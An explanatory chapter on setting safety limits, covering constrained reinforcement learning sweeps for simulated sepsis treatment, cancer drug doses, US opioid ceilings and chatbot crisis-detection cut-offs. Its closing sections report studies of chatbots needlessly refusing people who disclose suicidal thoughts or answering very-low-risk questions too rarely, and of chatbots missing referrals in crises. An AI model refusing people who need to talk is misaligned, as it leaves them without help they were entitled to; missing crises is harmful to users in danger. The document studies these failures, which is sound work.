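In principle, loosening a limit can't reduce the best attainable benefit, because every policy that meets a 4% limit also meets a 5% one. But a learning program may not find the best policy, so in real sweeps the measured benefit can fall as the limit loosens.

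### Sepsis treatment with limits from 2.8 to 3.3

*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, the 2026 study with a lactate cut-off of 8.5 mmol/L, includes a sweep of this kind. Its programs treat a simulated sepsis patient for 96 hours by adjusting oxygen, vasopressors and fluids, and can make only a limited number of decisions. The decisions come at regular intervals under equal timing, while under adaptive timing the program also sets the wait before the next decision, from half an hour to 36 hours.

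The researchers wanted lactate to stay below 8.5 at each decision and between decisions. As a safety margin, they trained the programs with much lower limits, from 2.8 for programs with five decisions to 3.5 for programs with 20.

The sweep varied the limit from 2.8 to 3.3, with the number of decisions fixed at ten. It covered two algorithms designed to stay within a limit, CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) and the related PCPO, each with both kinds of timing. Two results were recorded: the average SOFA score for organ failure and the share of runs in which lactate stayed below 8.5 from hour 20 onwards.

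Neither the safety rate nor the SOFA score rose or fell steadily as the limit changed. CPO with adaptive timing kept lactate safe in nearly every run, but only at some limits. PCPO with adaptive timing did well at the lower limits but was less reliable at others. With equal timing, CPO had moderate safety rates at every limit, while PCPO had good SOFA scores but mostly lower safety rates. The researchers concluded that people should choose the limit, the algorithm and the timing together.

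They show the sweep as a graph. Their table for eight decisions, where the limit was 2.9, gives exact figures and makes the same point:

| Algorithm | Timing | Average SOFA score | Runs with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Adaptive | 7.85 | 100% |
| CPO | Equal | 8.15 | 0.6% |
| PCPO | Adaptive | 7.92 | 99.6% |
| PCPO | Equal | 8.06 | 4.6% |
| SAC (no limit) | Adaptive | 8.92 | 25.8% |
| SAC (no limit) | Equal | 8.25 | 0% |
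| TRPO (no limit) | Adaptive | 8.59 | 3.2% |
| TRPO (no limit) | Equal | 8.08 | 0.2% |

With CPO and a limit of 2.9, changing only the timing raises the share of safe runs from 0.6% to 100%. A hospital that used the same limit but kept its own schedule might get almost none of the safety benefit.

The SOFA scores differ much less. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) explains that the full score gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24. The sweep study leaves out blood clotting because too many readings were missing. The four programs with a limit are at most 0.3 points apart. The researchers call such differences modest and say nobody has established whether they matter to patients.

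Some of the gap may even come from how the study averages SOFA, which is over decisions. If a patient scores 10 for the first 48 hours and 6 for the next 48, the average over time is 8, but a program that makes two decisions in the first half and six in the second gets an average of 7. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by averaging over hours, which makes programs with different timing comparable.

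The sweep may also be uneven just because some training runs were unlucky. The researchers trained one policy for each method and tested it with five sets of random noise, so their error bars show how much the tests varied but not how much the policy would have changed if they had trained it again. Their advice to choose the three things together is sensible either way, but the sweep is weak evidence about which limit suits which algorithm.

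### Is a lactate of 8.5 safe?

The researchers call the 8.5 cut-off for lactate a conservative boundary in an appendix, but relatively permissive in their discussion of limitations. "Permissive" is more accurate, since they acknowledge that intensive care doctors consider a lactate above 2 abnormal and that levels above 4 are associated with significantly higher mortality. Fang and colleagues list 0.5 to 1.7 as the safe range in sepsis, so 8.5 is five times the top of that range.

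Under the study's definition, a patient could have a lactate of 8.4 from hour 20 to hour 96 and still count as safe. The program whose runs all counted as safe had an average lactate of 6.23, so most of those runs would probably fail with a cut-off of 4, let alone 2.

A loose cut-off can also hide differences between programs. In a further test, the researchers built simulators from groups of similar patients, and every method they tried kept lactate below 8.5. Differences between the methods appeared only when the researchers lowered the cut-off to 3.5. PCPO with adaptive timing still had a high safety rate at 3.5, which is better evidence for it than the results at 8.5.

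If the lactate limit were lowered from 8.5 to 2.0, many patients with severe sepsis could not meet a rule against ever exceeding it, because they arrive with a level already above 2. It would be more useful to report results at 2, 4 and 8.5, along with how many hours each patient spends above each level.

### One limit for six tasks

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) tested what happens when different tasks share a limit. Their program learns a cost from comparisons between pairs of runs and from labels that mark each run as safe or unsafe. They compared it with a program that was given the true cost.

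Three of their tasks involve simulated robots that run or walk, and the cost rises by 1 at every time step in which the robot moves too fast. In the other three, a robot must reach a target (Goal), push a box to a target (Push) or press the right button (Button), and the cost rises by 1 with each collision. Li's team normally give harder tasks looser limits. For comparison, they also trained every program with a limit of 20:

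| Task | Usual limit | Benefit with true cost, usual limit → 20 | Benefit with learned cost, usual limit → 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 → 2,803 | 2,367 → 2,565 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 → 3,075 | 2,659 → 2,790 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 → 6,248 | 5,247 → 5,761 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 (no change) | 23.41 (no change) |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 → 1.81 | 3.20 → 1.77 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 → 2.62 | 8.73 → 1.78 |

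The program with the true cost kept 38% of its benefit on Push and 29% on Button, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate the loss when they say that benefit fell to near zero for all methods on both. The loss was still severe and made the methods hard to tell apart. On Push, three of the four methods scored between 1.77 and 1.90.

For the running and walking robots, raising the limit from 5 to 20 gave the program with the true cost only 1 to 7% more benefit, while its violations rose from roughly 5 to roughly 20. A program will commit as many violations as the limit allows, even for a tiny gain. A limit copied from another setting can therefore be far too tight or needlessly loose, and if it is too loose, there will be no drop in performance to alert anyone.

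These figures don't justify the usual limits either. Li's team chose those limits to make the tests informative, and no one argued that the difficulty of pressing buttons makes 40 collisions more acceptable than 20. A hospital might likewise find that a 2% limit has serious drawbacks on a ward with sicker patients. This would be a reason to tell the committee about the drawbacks and ask it again, but it wouldn't show that 4% is acceptable there.

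### When the limit itself is uncertain

Sometimes people don't know exactly where the limit should be. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study programs that have to estimate it from noisy readings as they go. They mention cars on unfamiliar roads and dosing in trials of a new drug. For a cap on harm, their two main options are:

pessimistic limit = estimate − margin

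optimistic limit = estimate + margin

The paper's formulas express constraints as minimums, so their signs are reversed. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so quadrupling the readings halves it. Because limits can change, the estimate uses a window of recent readings that grows over time.

With high probability, every policy that meets the pessimistic limit also meets the true one, and every policy that meets the true limit also meets the optimistic one. A program that uses the pessimistic limit therefore breaks the true limit less often than one that uses the optimistic limit, but it also earns less reward. A limit between the two gives a result between them, at least if the program finds the best policy.

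In the warfarin interviews described earlier, patients would accept an average of 17.4 extra serious bleeds per 100 people. The 95% range for that average is about 15.6 to 19.2, so a pessimistic hospital would cap bleeding at 15.6 and an optimistic one at 19.2. Interviewing more patients would narrow the range but wouldn't reduce the disagreement among patients.

Zuo and He prove bounds on the total reward lost and the total violation that grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. If a program runs for 100 times as long, each bound grows only tenfold, so the bound on the average per episode falls to a tenth. These bounds still allow substantial harm early on. The pessimistic option can also fail at the start, when the margin may be so wide that no policy stays within the limit.

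The method suits limits that are facts about the world, such as the dose a body can tolerate. Its program receives a noisy reading of the limit at every step. No monitor measures how many bleeds are acceptable, so the only readings for that kind of limit are people's answers.

### Leaving the choice until later

A *limit-conditioned policy* takes the limit as an input, alongside the patient's condition. Training covers many different limits, and afterwards somebody enters the one they want. In the hospital with three policies, entering 5% would produce the mixture of A and B, and entering 2% would produce an equal mixture of B and C. The hospital can then run a sweep without retraining, and a committee can look at the results before choosing a limit.

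The program may behave badly at limits that were rare in its training. The sepsis sweep suggests that a policy that works at 2.9 and 3.1 may not work at 3.0. A hospital should test the exact value it plans to use and block any value it hasn't tested.

*Resilient constrained learning* starts with a limit but lets the program relax it at a price:

maximise *R*(π) − *h*(*u*), subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d* + *u*

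Here *u* is how far the program relaxes the limit, and *h*(*u*) is the penalty for doing so. The program keeps relaxing the limit as long as the benefit of allowing each extra point of harm is greater than the added penalty.

Suppose the three-policy hospital sets a limit of 2% and requires at least 1 unit of extra benefit for each percentage point added to the limit. Between 2% and 3%, each extra point of harm adds 1.5 units, so the program relaxes the limit. Beyond 3%, an extra point adds only 0.67, so it stops there. Benefit rises from 6.5 to 8, and harm rises from 2% to 3%. If the hospital had started with a limit of 5%, the program would not have changed it. With several limits under the same requirement, it would relax the ones where an extra point of harm adds the most benefit.

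This method is useful when a committee has set limits that no policy can meet all at once, because the program finds a compromise instead of failing. But whether a limit holds now depends on the penalty for exceeding it. A penalty of 2 would have kept the 2% limit, while a penalty of 0.5 would have let it rise to 6%. The method can also remove protection from the people who are hardest to treat safely. If keeping the limit for patients with kidney failure sacrifices the most benefit, the program will give up that limit first.

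### Who chooses then?

Both methods move the decision about the limit to someone who may not have the authority to make it. With a limit-conditioned policy, that could be a doctor on a busy night shift or an administrator who wants shorter stays. With a resilient method, it is probably the engineer who sets the penalty for relaxing the limit, and the committee may believe its 2% limit still applies.

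A committee can keep control of a limit by approving a range in advance, naming who may move the limit within it, and requiring a record of each change. For a resilient method, the committee should approve the penalty for relaxing a limit, see the relaxed limit before anyone uses the policy, and list the harms whose limits may never move. Adjustable limits could also let a doctor enter one for each patient, as long as it stays within the hospital's limit.

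### How to run a sweep

1. **Find the two ends.** Train one policy with no limit and another that only minimises harm. In the three-policy hospital this gives 6% and 1%, and the interesting limits lie between them. A sweep from 2.8 to 3.3 covers a narrow range, so it may miss both ends.
2. **Hold everything else still.** Use the same algorithm, timing and test patients at every limit. Other settings can change harm as much as the limit does. On the Goal task, Li and colleagues varied how far above the limit the learned cost should place unsafe runs. Collisions fell from 28 to 16, although the limit stayed at 20.
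3. **Train several times at each limit.** Five training runs with different random starts are a reasonable minimum. Report the worst as well as the average, because the hospital will use one policy and not the average of five.
4. **Report the real harm beside the proxy event.** One of the methods that Li's team compared had a learned cost of 0.12 on Goal, almost exactly at its learned limit of zero. Its true cost was 26.97, about a third above the true limit of 20. It had learned which runs were worse than others, but not how much worse the bad ones were.
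5. **Work out the price of each step between neighbouring limits.** On Button, the program with the true cost gave up 6.34 units to avoid about 20 collisions, or 0.32 per collision. But with only two limits, nobody can tell whether the loss was gradual or came all at once, so add more limits wherever benefit drops sharply.
6. **Check whether tight limits are feasible.** If harm stays above the limit in every training run and the multiplier keeps climbing, compare the limit with the policy that only minimises harm. If that policy can't keep the limit either, the limit is probably infeasible. If it can, the training is at fault.
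7. **Fix the limit before the final test.** Write down the limit, the cut-off, the algorithm and the timing, then test the policy once on patients who played no part in the sweep, just as a Seldonian program tests its policy on separate data.

If benefit drops sharply as the limit tightens, the point where the drop begins is a natural place to consider setting the limit. The committee may still choose a stricter limit if it decides that preventing the harm justifies the lost benefit.

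### From simulated patients to real ones

The sepsis sweep used a simulator the researchers built from one patient's records. In the table for eight decisions, CPO with adaptive timing kept lactate below 8.5 in all 500 test runs. By the 3/*n* rule, that suggests a failure rate of at most 0.6%, but only for that policy and that simulated patient.

The simulator also leaves out blood pressure, which matters on a ward. It tracks bilirubin, consciousness, urine output, lactate and two measures of blood oxygen. Its basic equations make vasopressors raise lactate and fluids lower it, although a neural network can partly correct those equations. The reward also penalises vasopressors, so it isn't surprising that both versions of CPO gave almost none when the researchers looked more closely at their treatment. On a real ward, the same policy might leave a patient's blood pressure dangerously low,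 and no sweep of limits in this simulator could reveal that.

Li's robots have no such gaps, because the simulated task is the whole task. But the preference labels were unusually clean because a computer produced them from the true costs. When the researchers added errors to 30% of the labels on Goal, the learned costs ended up about five times as far from the true costs. Clinicians who label difficult cases will disagree with each other, so a limit learned from their labels could be quite inaccurate.

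Simulated sweeps are good for finding problems, such as a limit that works with only one timing scheme or a cut-off that every program passes, but much worse for choosing the number. A hospital that has picked a limit this way could next run the program on live data with its recommendations hidden from staff. This would show how often the program recommends something dangerous, such as no vasopressor for a patient whose pressure is 50, but not how the patient's lactate would have changed if staff had followed the advice.

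## Limits that proved too loose or too tight in care

Some faults in a limit appear only when it is applied to real people, because simulated patients can't drop out of treatment, complain or go elsewhere. This happened with the side-effect limits used to set doses of cancer drugs, American ceilings on opioid doses, and the cut-offs that determine when a chatbot treats a user as being in danger.

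### Cancer drugs at the highest tolerated dose

Patients in later trials, and then ordinary patients, have usually received the highest dose that met the phase I trial's target toxicity level. Friends of Cancer Research's *Interpreting Data from Dose-Finding Studies in Early Phase Oncology Trials* (2023) explains that this custom suits many newer drugs less well than it suited older chemotherapy. The newer drugs often act on one particular molecule and can reach their full effect well below the highest tolerated dose, and some work less well at the highest doses than at moderate ones.

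A phase I trial usually counts dose-limiting toxicities only in the first few weeks of treatment, so it misses severe side effects that come later. If a drug causes a severe side effect each month in 5% of the patients who haven't yet had one, a one-month count gives a rate of 5%, far below a target of 30%. But 26% of patients will have had one after six months, and 46% after a year.

The count also leaves out mild side effects that last. If 40 of 100 patients have grade 2 diarrhoea (four to six extra bowel movements a day) for five months, they have 6,000 days of diarrhoea between them, none of it dose-limiting. A patient might put up with this for a few weeks of chemotherapy, but people take many of the newer drugs for months or years. Friends of Cancer Research points out that persistent nausea can lead to profound weight loss and that nerve damage can become irreversible.

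Sotorasib, a pill for lung cancers with a mutation called KRAS G12C, shows how little a count of dose-limiting toxicities may constrain a dose. In its first trial, 129 patients took up to 960 mg a day. Fifteen had grade 3 or 4 side effects that doctors attributed to the drug, but no patient had one that counted as dose-limiting. Because the limit never stopped the dose from rising, the maker, Amgen, went ahead with the highest dose it had tried.

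According to HCN, a health news site, the FDA gave sotorasib accelerated approval at 960 mg in 2021 but required Amgen to compare that dose with 240 mg. There was a good reason to suspect that the lower dose might be enough. Patients who take four times as much sotorasib have only about 1.3 times as much of it in their blood. Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues, in *Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily*, reported the comparison in 2024:

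| Result | 960 mg (104 patients) | 240 mg (105 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank enough to count as a response | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Tumour shrank or stayed stable | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| Median time until the cancer grew or the patient died | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Diarrhoea | 39.4% | 31.7% |
| Nausea | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| Raised ALT (a sign of liver damage) | 14.4% | 17.3% |

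For every 100 patients, those on 960 mg had about eight more responses and eight more cases of diarrhoea than those on 240 mg. Severe side effects were also more common at 960 mg, according to HCN. If these differences were real, someone who values a response much more than avoiding a bout of diarrhoea would still choose the higher dose, but the trial was too small to establish that they were. The 95% range for the difference in responses runs from about 4 percentage points in favour of 240 mg to 20 in favour of 960 mg. The trial would have needed about 500 patients in each group to have a good chance of confirming an eight-point difference.

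Amgen argued in *LUMAKRAS® (sotorasib) Dose Comparison Study Results* that the data as a whole favoured 960 mg. CancerNetwork's *Sotorasib at 960 mg Plus Panitumumab Emerges as SOC* reports a later trial in colorectal cancer that also favoured the higher dose, with 24 deaths compared with 28 at the lower dose, but the difference was again not statistically significant. In December 2023, Amgen announced that the FDA considered the required comparison complete and that the approved dose for lung cancer would stay at 960 mg.

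The toxicity limit for sotorasib was too loose to guide the choice between the two doses. It permitted both, and nobody compared them in a randomised trial until after patients were taking the higher one. People often cite sotorasib as a case of overdosing, but that hasn't been proven.

### Project Optimus

The FDA's cancer centre began Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose doses. Its stated aim is a dose that maximises a drug's safety and tolerability as well as its efficacy. In guidance drafted in 2023 and completed in August 2024, the FDA recommends that companies compare several doses, preferably in a randomised trial, before applying for approval. The FDA doesn't expect the trial to be large enough to prove that one dose is better.

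That concession keeps the trials affordable, but it means many will end as the sotorasib trial did, with suggestive differences that people can interpret either way. Larger trials would have a drawback for patients too. According to Friends of Cancer Research, only 9% of drugs that enter phase I trials reach approval, so most patients in a dose comparison would be helping to refine a drug that never reaches the market. Still, a small comparison before approval is better than none, because it gives a company evidence about a lower dose before it has built its main trials around a higher one.

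The new approach also depends on measuring lasting mild harm. Trial teams often do this by counting how many patients reduce, interrupt or stop a drug. These counts are easy to collect, but a patient may skip a dose because of diarrhoea or because of a holiday, so teams need to record the reason. They can also ask patients directly. In the US trial N1048, patients reported their symptoms electronically, and their answers appeared on the form that doctors used to grade side effects. Doctors could disagree with a patient's answer but had to look at it first.

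### Opioid dose ceilings

In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline for primary care doctors who prescribe opioids for chronic pain. It gave doses in *morphine milligram equivalents* (MME), which put different opioids on one scale. Oxycodone counts 1.5 times as much as morphine, so 60 mg of oxycodone a day is 90 MME.

The CDC advised doctors to reassess the benefits and risks before raising a dose to 50 MME a day or more. It advised them to avoid raising a dose to 90 or more, or to justify the decision carefully. The advice was voluntary and didn't cover cancer treatment, palliative care or end-of-life care. Both figures applied to dose increases. For patients who were already taking more than 90, the CDC suggested offering a chance to reconsider the dose and, if they agreed, reducing it gradually.

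The case for some ceiling was strong. *Opioid Prescriptions for Chronic Pain and Overdose* (Dunn and colleagues, 2010) followed 9,940 patients in a health plan in Washington State. About 0.2% of those taking less than 20 MME had an overdose each year, compared with 0.7% of those taking 50 to 99 and 1.8% of those taking 100 or more. Only 51 patients had an overdose, and sicker patients may have received higher doses, which would exaggerate the effect of the dose. But other studies also found more overdoses at higher doses.

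There was also little sign of a benefit to set against this risk. In the SPACE trial (Krebs et al., 2018), 240 patients with chronic back pain or arthritis received either opioids or other painkillers. After a year, the opioid group functioned no better and had slightly more pain. The trial compared drugs, not doses, and excluded people already on long-term opioids. A visible number also gives a doctor a reason to pause before increasing the dose again, which a general warning may not do.

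None of this evidence shows that danger begins at 90. The risk in Dunn's data rises throughout, so a ceiling of 70 or 110 would have been about as defensible. The arbitrariness matters little if the number only prompts a doctor to think again, but a great deal if a computer blocks the prescription.

### How advice became a hard limit

Other organisations soon wrote the numbers into their own rules. In 2018 Walmart announced that its pharmacies would restrict first opioid prescriptions for acute pain to 50 MME a day and seven days' supply, although the CDC had chosen 50 as a point for reassessing doses in chronic pain. From 2019, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, had its drug plans alert pharmacists to consult the prescriber when a patient's total daily dose reached 90 MME. Plans could also add a firm block at 200 or above. Some state programmes and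 private insurers required special authorisation above 90, and a widely used measure of healthcare quality counted the share of patients above that dose.

A doctor could overrule many of these checks, but each one took time, and a patient on a high dose now made the doctor's figures look worse. The easiest way to satisfy all the rules was to reduce the dose, so a number meant to slow future increases became a reason to take medicine away from people who had used it for years.

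In April 2019 three people who wrote the CDC's 2016 opioid guideline objected publicly to inflexible dose limits and abrupt dose reductions. The same month, the FDA warned of withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide among patients whose doctors had suddenly stopped or rapidly reduced their opioids.

### What happened after tapering

In *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids*, Agnoli and colleagues (2021) examined insurance records of 113,618 patients who had taken a stable average dose of at least 50 MME for a year. The researchers defined a *taper* as a fall of at least 15% in average daily dose, and compared periods after a taper began with periods without one.

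In one study, patients had 9.3 emergency or hospital visits for overdose or withdrawal per 100 patients a year after tapering, compared with 5.5 without it. They had 7.6 visits for a mental health crisis, which included depression, anxiety and suicide attempts, compared with 3.3 without tapering. After adjusting for differences between patients, the rate with tapering was 1.68 times as high for overdose or withdrawal and 2.28 times as high for mental health crises. Faster reductions were associated with higher rates of both.

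These are associations, and some of the difference may come from the reasons for tapering. A doctor may reduce a dose because a patient has started drinking, seems depressed or has run out of pills early. Such a patient would have been at higher risk anyway, and insurance records seldom contain the reason. Doctors may also cut doses fastest when they are most worried, which could help explain the link with speed. The first outcome also combines overdose with withdrawal, which is an expected effect of reducing an opioid too quickly.

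In *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, Larochelle and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce these problems by excluding patients whose records suggested misuse and analysing the rest as if they had entered a trial. After 11 months, 1.10% of the tapering patients had experienced an overdose or a suicide event, compared with 0.96% of those on a stable dose, or about one extra event for every 700 patients. This figure is smaller than Agnoli's partly because the outcome was narrower, but it suggests that careful tapering is less dangerous than Agnoli's rates might imply.

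Both studies included tapers for any reason, so we can't tell how many of these events the ceilings caused. But the evidence undermines an assumption behind the hard limits, that lowering a patient's dose from 120 MME to 60 makes that patient as safe as someone who has always taken 60. Patients who have always taken 60 may be safer than patients who take 120, but the body of a patient brought down from 120 has adapted to the higher dose. The pain may also return, and some patients may turn to illegal drugs of unknown strength.

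In November 2022 the CDC replaced its opioid guideline. The new version removed the dose thresholds of 50 and 90 from the formal recommendations, though the supporting text still describes 50 as a level beyond which many patients gain little. It told doctors not to stop opioids abruptly unless there were signs of a life-threatening problem, and suggested reductions of 10% a month or slower for people who had taken them for a year or more. It also said its recommendations were not inflexible standards.

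Another danger of a hard limit in a calculated unit is that the conversion factor can change when the dose hasn't. The CDC's conversion table counted hydromorphone, a strong opioid, as four times as strong as morphine in 2016 and five times as strong in 2022. A patient taking 20 mg a day therefore went from 80 to 100 MME on the same dose. Any insurer that adopted the new table but still blocked prescriptions at 90 MME would have started to block this one.

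### How a chatbot's cut-off works

Companies that run chatbots often use a *classifier*, a separate program that scores how likely a user is to be in danger. When the score passes a cut-off, which the company normally chooses, the system shows a crisis line, changes how the chatbot replies, or sends the conversation to a human reviewer.

Suppose 1,500 of every million users are in danger in a given week. A company could choose between two cut-offs on an invented classifier:

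| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users in danger whom it flags | 95% | 70% |
| Share of other users whom it flags | 2% | 0.1% |
| Users in danger whom it misses | 75 | 450 |
| Other users whom it flags | 19,970 | about 1,000 |

Either cut-off misses some people in danger and interrupts some who are not. With the lower cut-off, only about one flagged user in 15 is in danger. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) makes a similar point that when a condition is rare, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

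A company needs a separate cut-off for each response, because some needless responses do more harm than others. By the formula for the threshold probability, if missing someone in danger is 99 times as bad as showing a needless banner, the company should show the banner whenever the risk is above 1%. A needless message to a parent can expose a private conversation and start a family row. If missing someone in danger is only 19 times as bad as sending a needless message, the risk should be above 5% before anyone sends it.

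Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, describes a mild response of this kind. Its classifier flags even fictional stories about suicide and brings up a banner with local helplines, which a novelist can ignore. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes OpenAI's most intrusive response, which involves more steps. Adult users can name somebody for the company to notify. If an automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that a notification may follow. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, and the contact receives a short message that includes none of the conversation.

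### What a small share means at ChatGPT's scale

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the share stayed the same, the number rose to about 1.35 million.

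Staff would have to review about 8,000 cases an hour to cover all of them. A service of this size can have staff review only a small share, so most people in danger depend on the software alone.

OpenAI also tested how ChatGPT replied in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its updated model complied with the company's standards in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the remaining 9% can't be applied to all 1.35 million people in danger each week. The company reports that non-compliant replies in ordinary use fell by about 65%, but it doesn't give the starting rate. If 1% of the people in danger received a bad reply, that would be 13,500 people a week, and if 0.1% did, 1,350. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer, so they can't judge whether the remaining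 harm is acceptable.

OpenAI wrote the standards itself, with help from more than 170 clinicians. Clinicians who rated replies on mental health as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. Whether a model met a rule that 95% of replies must comply would therefore depend heavily on who judged the replies.

### Crises that chatbots miss

Outside testers have mostly found that chatbots avoid giving dangerous information but often do too little to help the person. Mpathic, a Seattle company, had clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each with 10 to 15 turns. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the six models tested seldom gave dangerous answers but had trouble when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

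For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and listed specific things a good reply should do in each. The median model of the 25 tested met 94.5% of the requirements to avoid harmful content, but only 70.3% of those about directing users to help and 46% of those about calming the situation.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step that a clinician had specified for getting help. This will probably be the most quoted figure, but it doesn't mean that a third of users got no help. The final reply offered no route to another person in 18% of those incomplete cases (about 6% of all fully recognised crises), and the whole conversation offered none in 5.5% (about 2%). The models would exceed a 5% limit on "missed referrals" by a wide margin under the first definition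 and narrowly under the second, but would meet it under the third.

The results have some weaknesses. Three AI models did the grading, although they agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other, and the ranking is sensitive to reply length. The strongest model met 88.4% of the weighted requirements, compared with a median of 71.4%, so existing technology could avoid a good part of the shortfall.

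Testing only single messages can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 models responded appropriately to nearly 99% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% and 78% of multi-turn conversations, which also covered less clear-cut situations. These are the company's own tests, and it has since released newer models, but a limit based only on single messages would have missed most of the problem.

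### Alerts for parents

A dispute about OpenAI's protections for teenagers shows how hard it is to check a cut-off from outside. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, with optional alerts for parents, in August 2026. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, sent more than 4,000 prompts from accounts posing as teenagers, before and after the launch. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but only a handful of alerts reached the linked parents. Clinical reviewers considered much of the advice sound.

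Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* adds that the alerts came only on much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The system may send alerts only after evidence builds up, which would reduce false alarms but fail a teenager whose first conversation is an emergency. ChatGPT also missed more than a quarter of the referrals the organisation considered necessary. It fell short of the organisation's 95% benchmark on three of five severe harms.

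OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would explain the missing alerts on new accounts just as well. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing when the controls became active on the test accounts. The missed referrals are a separate problem, because the chatbot can include a referral in its reply without a linked parent.

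### Needless refusals

The opposite failure is to turn away someone who needs to talk. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a reply as a refusal if it declined to engage or gave only a referral or disclaimer. Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused 21 to 28% of the posts, depending on the data set. Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5 to 19% and GPT-4o-mini 3 to 7%, while most of the others almost never refused.

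Replies that engaged with the person could still be poor. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, between 18% and 64% of each model's replies had at least one fault on the researchers' list, most often inattention to what the person had written. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them refuse less but didn't reliably reduce these faults. Giving them a protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and faults. An AI model graded the replies, and several of the models tested are small or old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's leading chatbots. But the protocol's effect shows that a company doesn't always have to accept more of one error to get less of the other.

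A chatbot built for mental health can also be too cautious. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, tested Ash, a product of the company where several of them work, on 30 questions related to suicide. Clinicians had rated how risky each question was to answer. Ash gave direct answers to 5% of the questions with very low risk, while three versions of GPT-5 answered all of them. At the second-highest level of risk, Ash never answered directly, and the GPT-5 versions did so 34 to 79% of the time. So Ash was too tight at the bottom of the scale, and the general models look too loose near the top. (Anthropic reports that its models refuse at most 0.075% of harmless requests on these subjects, but it wrote those requests itself.)

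The same team also audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash. A classifier detects risk and shows a banner with crisis resources, and the chatbot is separately trained to offer help itself. The classifier's fast first stage flags broadly, and its slower second stage removes false alarms. Reviewers found 80 conversations with real risk that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

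Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that an AI judge had flagged for possible risk. But clinicians found no real risk in 264 of those, and the rate among the other 536 is 0.56%. That figure is a minimum, because nobody reviewed conversations that neither the judge nor the classifier flagged. In the second half of the audit, the team sent conversations to clinicians only if the judge had flagged them in three of four runs, whereas one run had been enough before. Failures fell from three to none, but the stricter rule would tend to lower the count even if the product hadn't changed.

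### Lawsuits and a new law

Much of the pressure to revise these safeguards has come from families. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. By February 2026 a court had combined several cases about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California, and OpenAI said lawyers planned to file more. These are allegations, and a single death can't establish how often a safeguard fails, but it can reveal a kind of failure that a company's tests didn't cover.

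California's governor signed a law named after Raine in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, it includes requirements on crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks, and takes effect in July 2027. OpenAI endorsed the bill. Common Sense Media sponsored it, and so has an interest in showing that the law is needed. Its testing institute also receives money from the OpenAI Foundation.

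### Telling a loose limit from a tight one

People who run a system tend to notice that a limit is too loose before they notice that one is too tight, unless they follow up with the people they turned away. A limit that is too loose mostly harms people who are still in the system's records, such as those taking the cancer drug or talking to the chatbot, so anyone who looks beyond the official count can find them. A limit that is too tight often harms people who have left. When a clinic stops prescribing to a patient, its average dose falls and its records look better, even if the patient has overdosed and is in a hospital elsewhere.

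| What people notice | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The limit never affects a decision, but many patients cut down or stop treatment | Too loose | Harm that is milder or later than the count allows |
| The counted harm falls, but emergency visits or deaths from all causes don't | Too tight, or aimed at the wrong event | What happened to people who lost access |
| Staff often ask for exceptions, and reviewers grant most of them | Too tight | Which patients the exceptions have in common |
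| Missed cases and false alarms are both common | Poor detection or a poor response | Whether better information or a better response reduces both |

These signs help narrow down where to look, but none of them proves that a limit is too loose or too tight. A limit may never affect a decision because the treatment is safe, and reviewers may grant most exceptions because they are busy.

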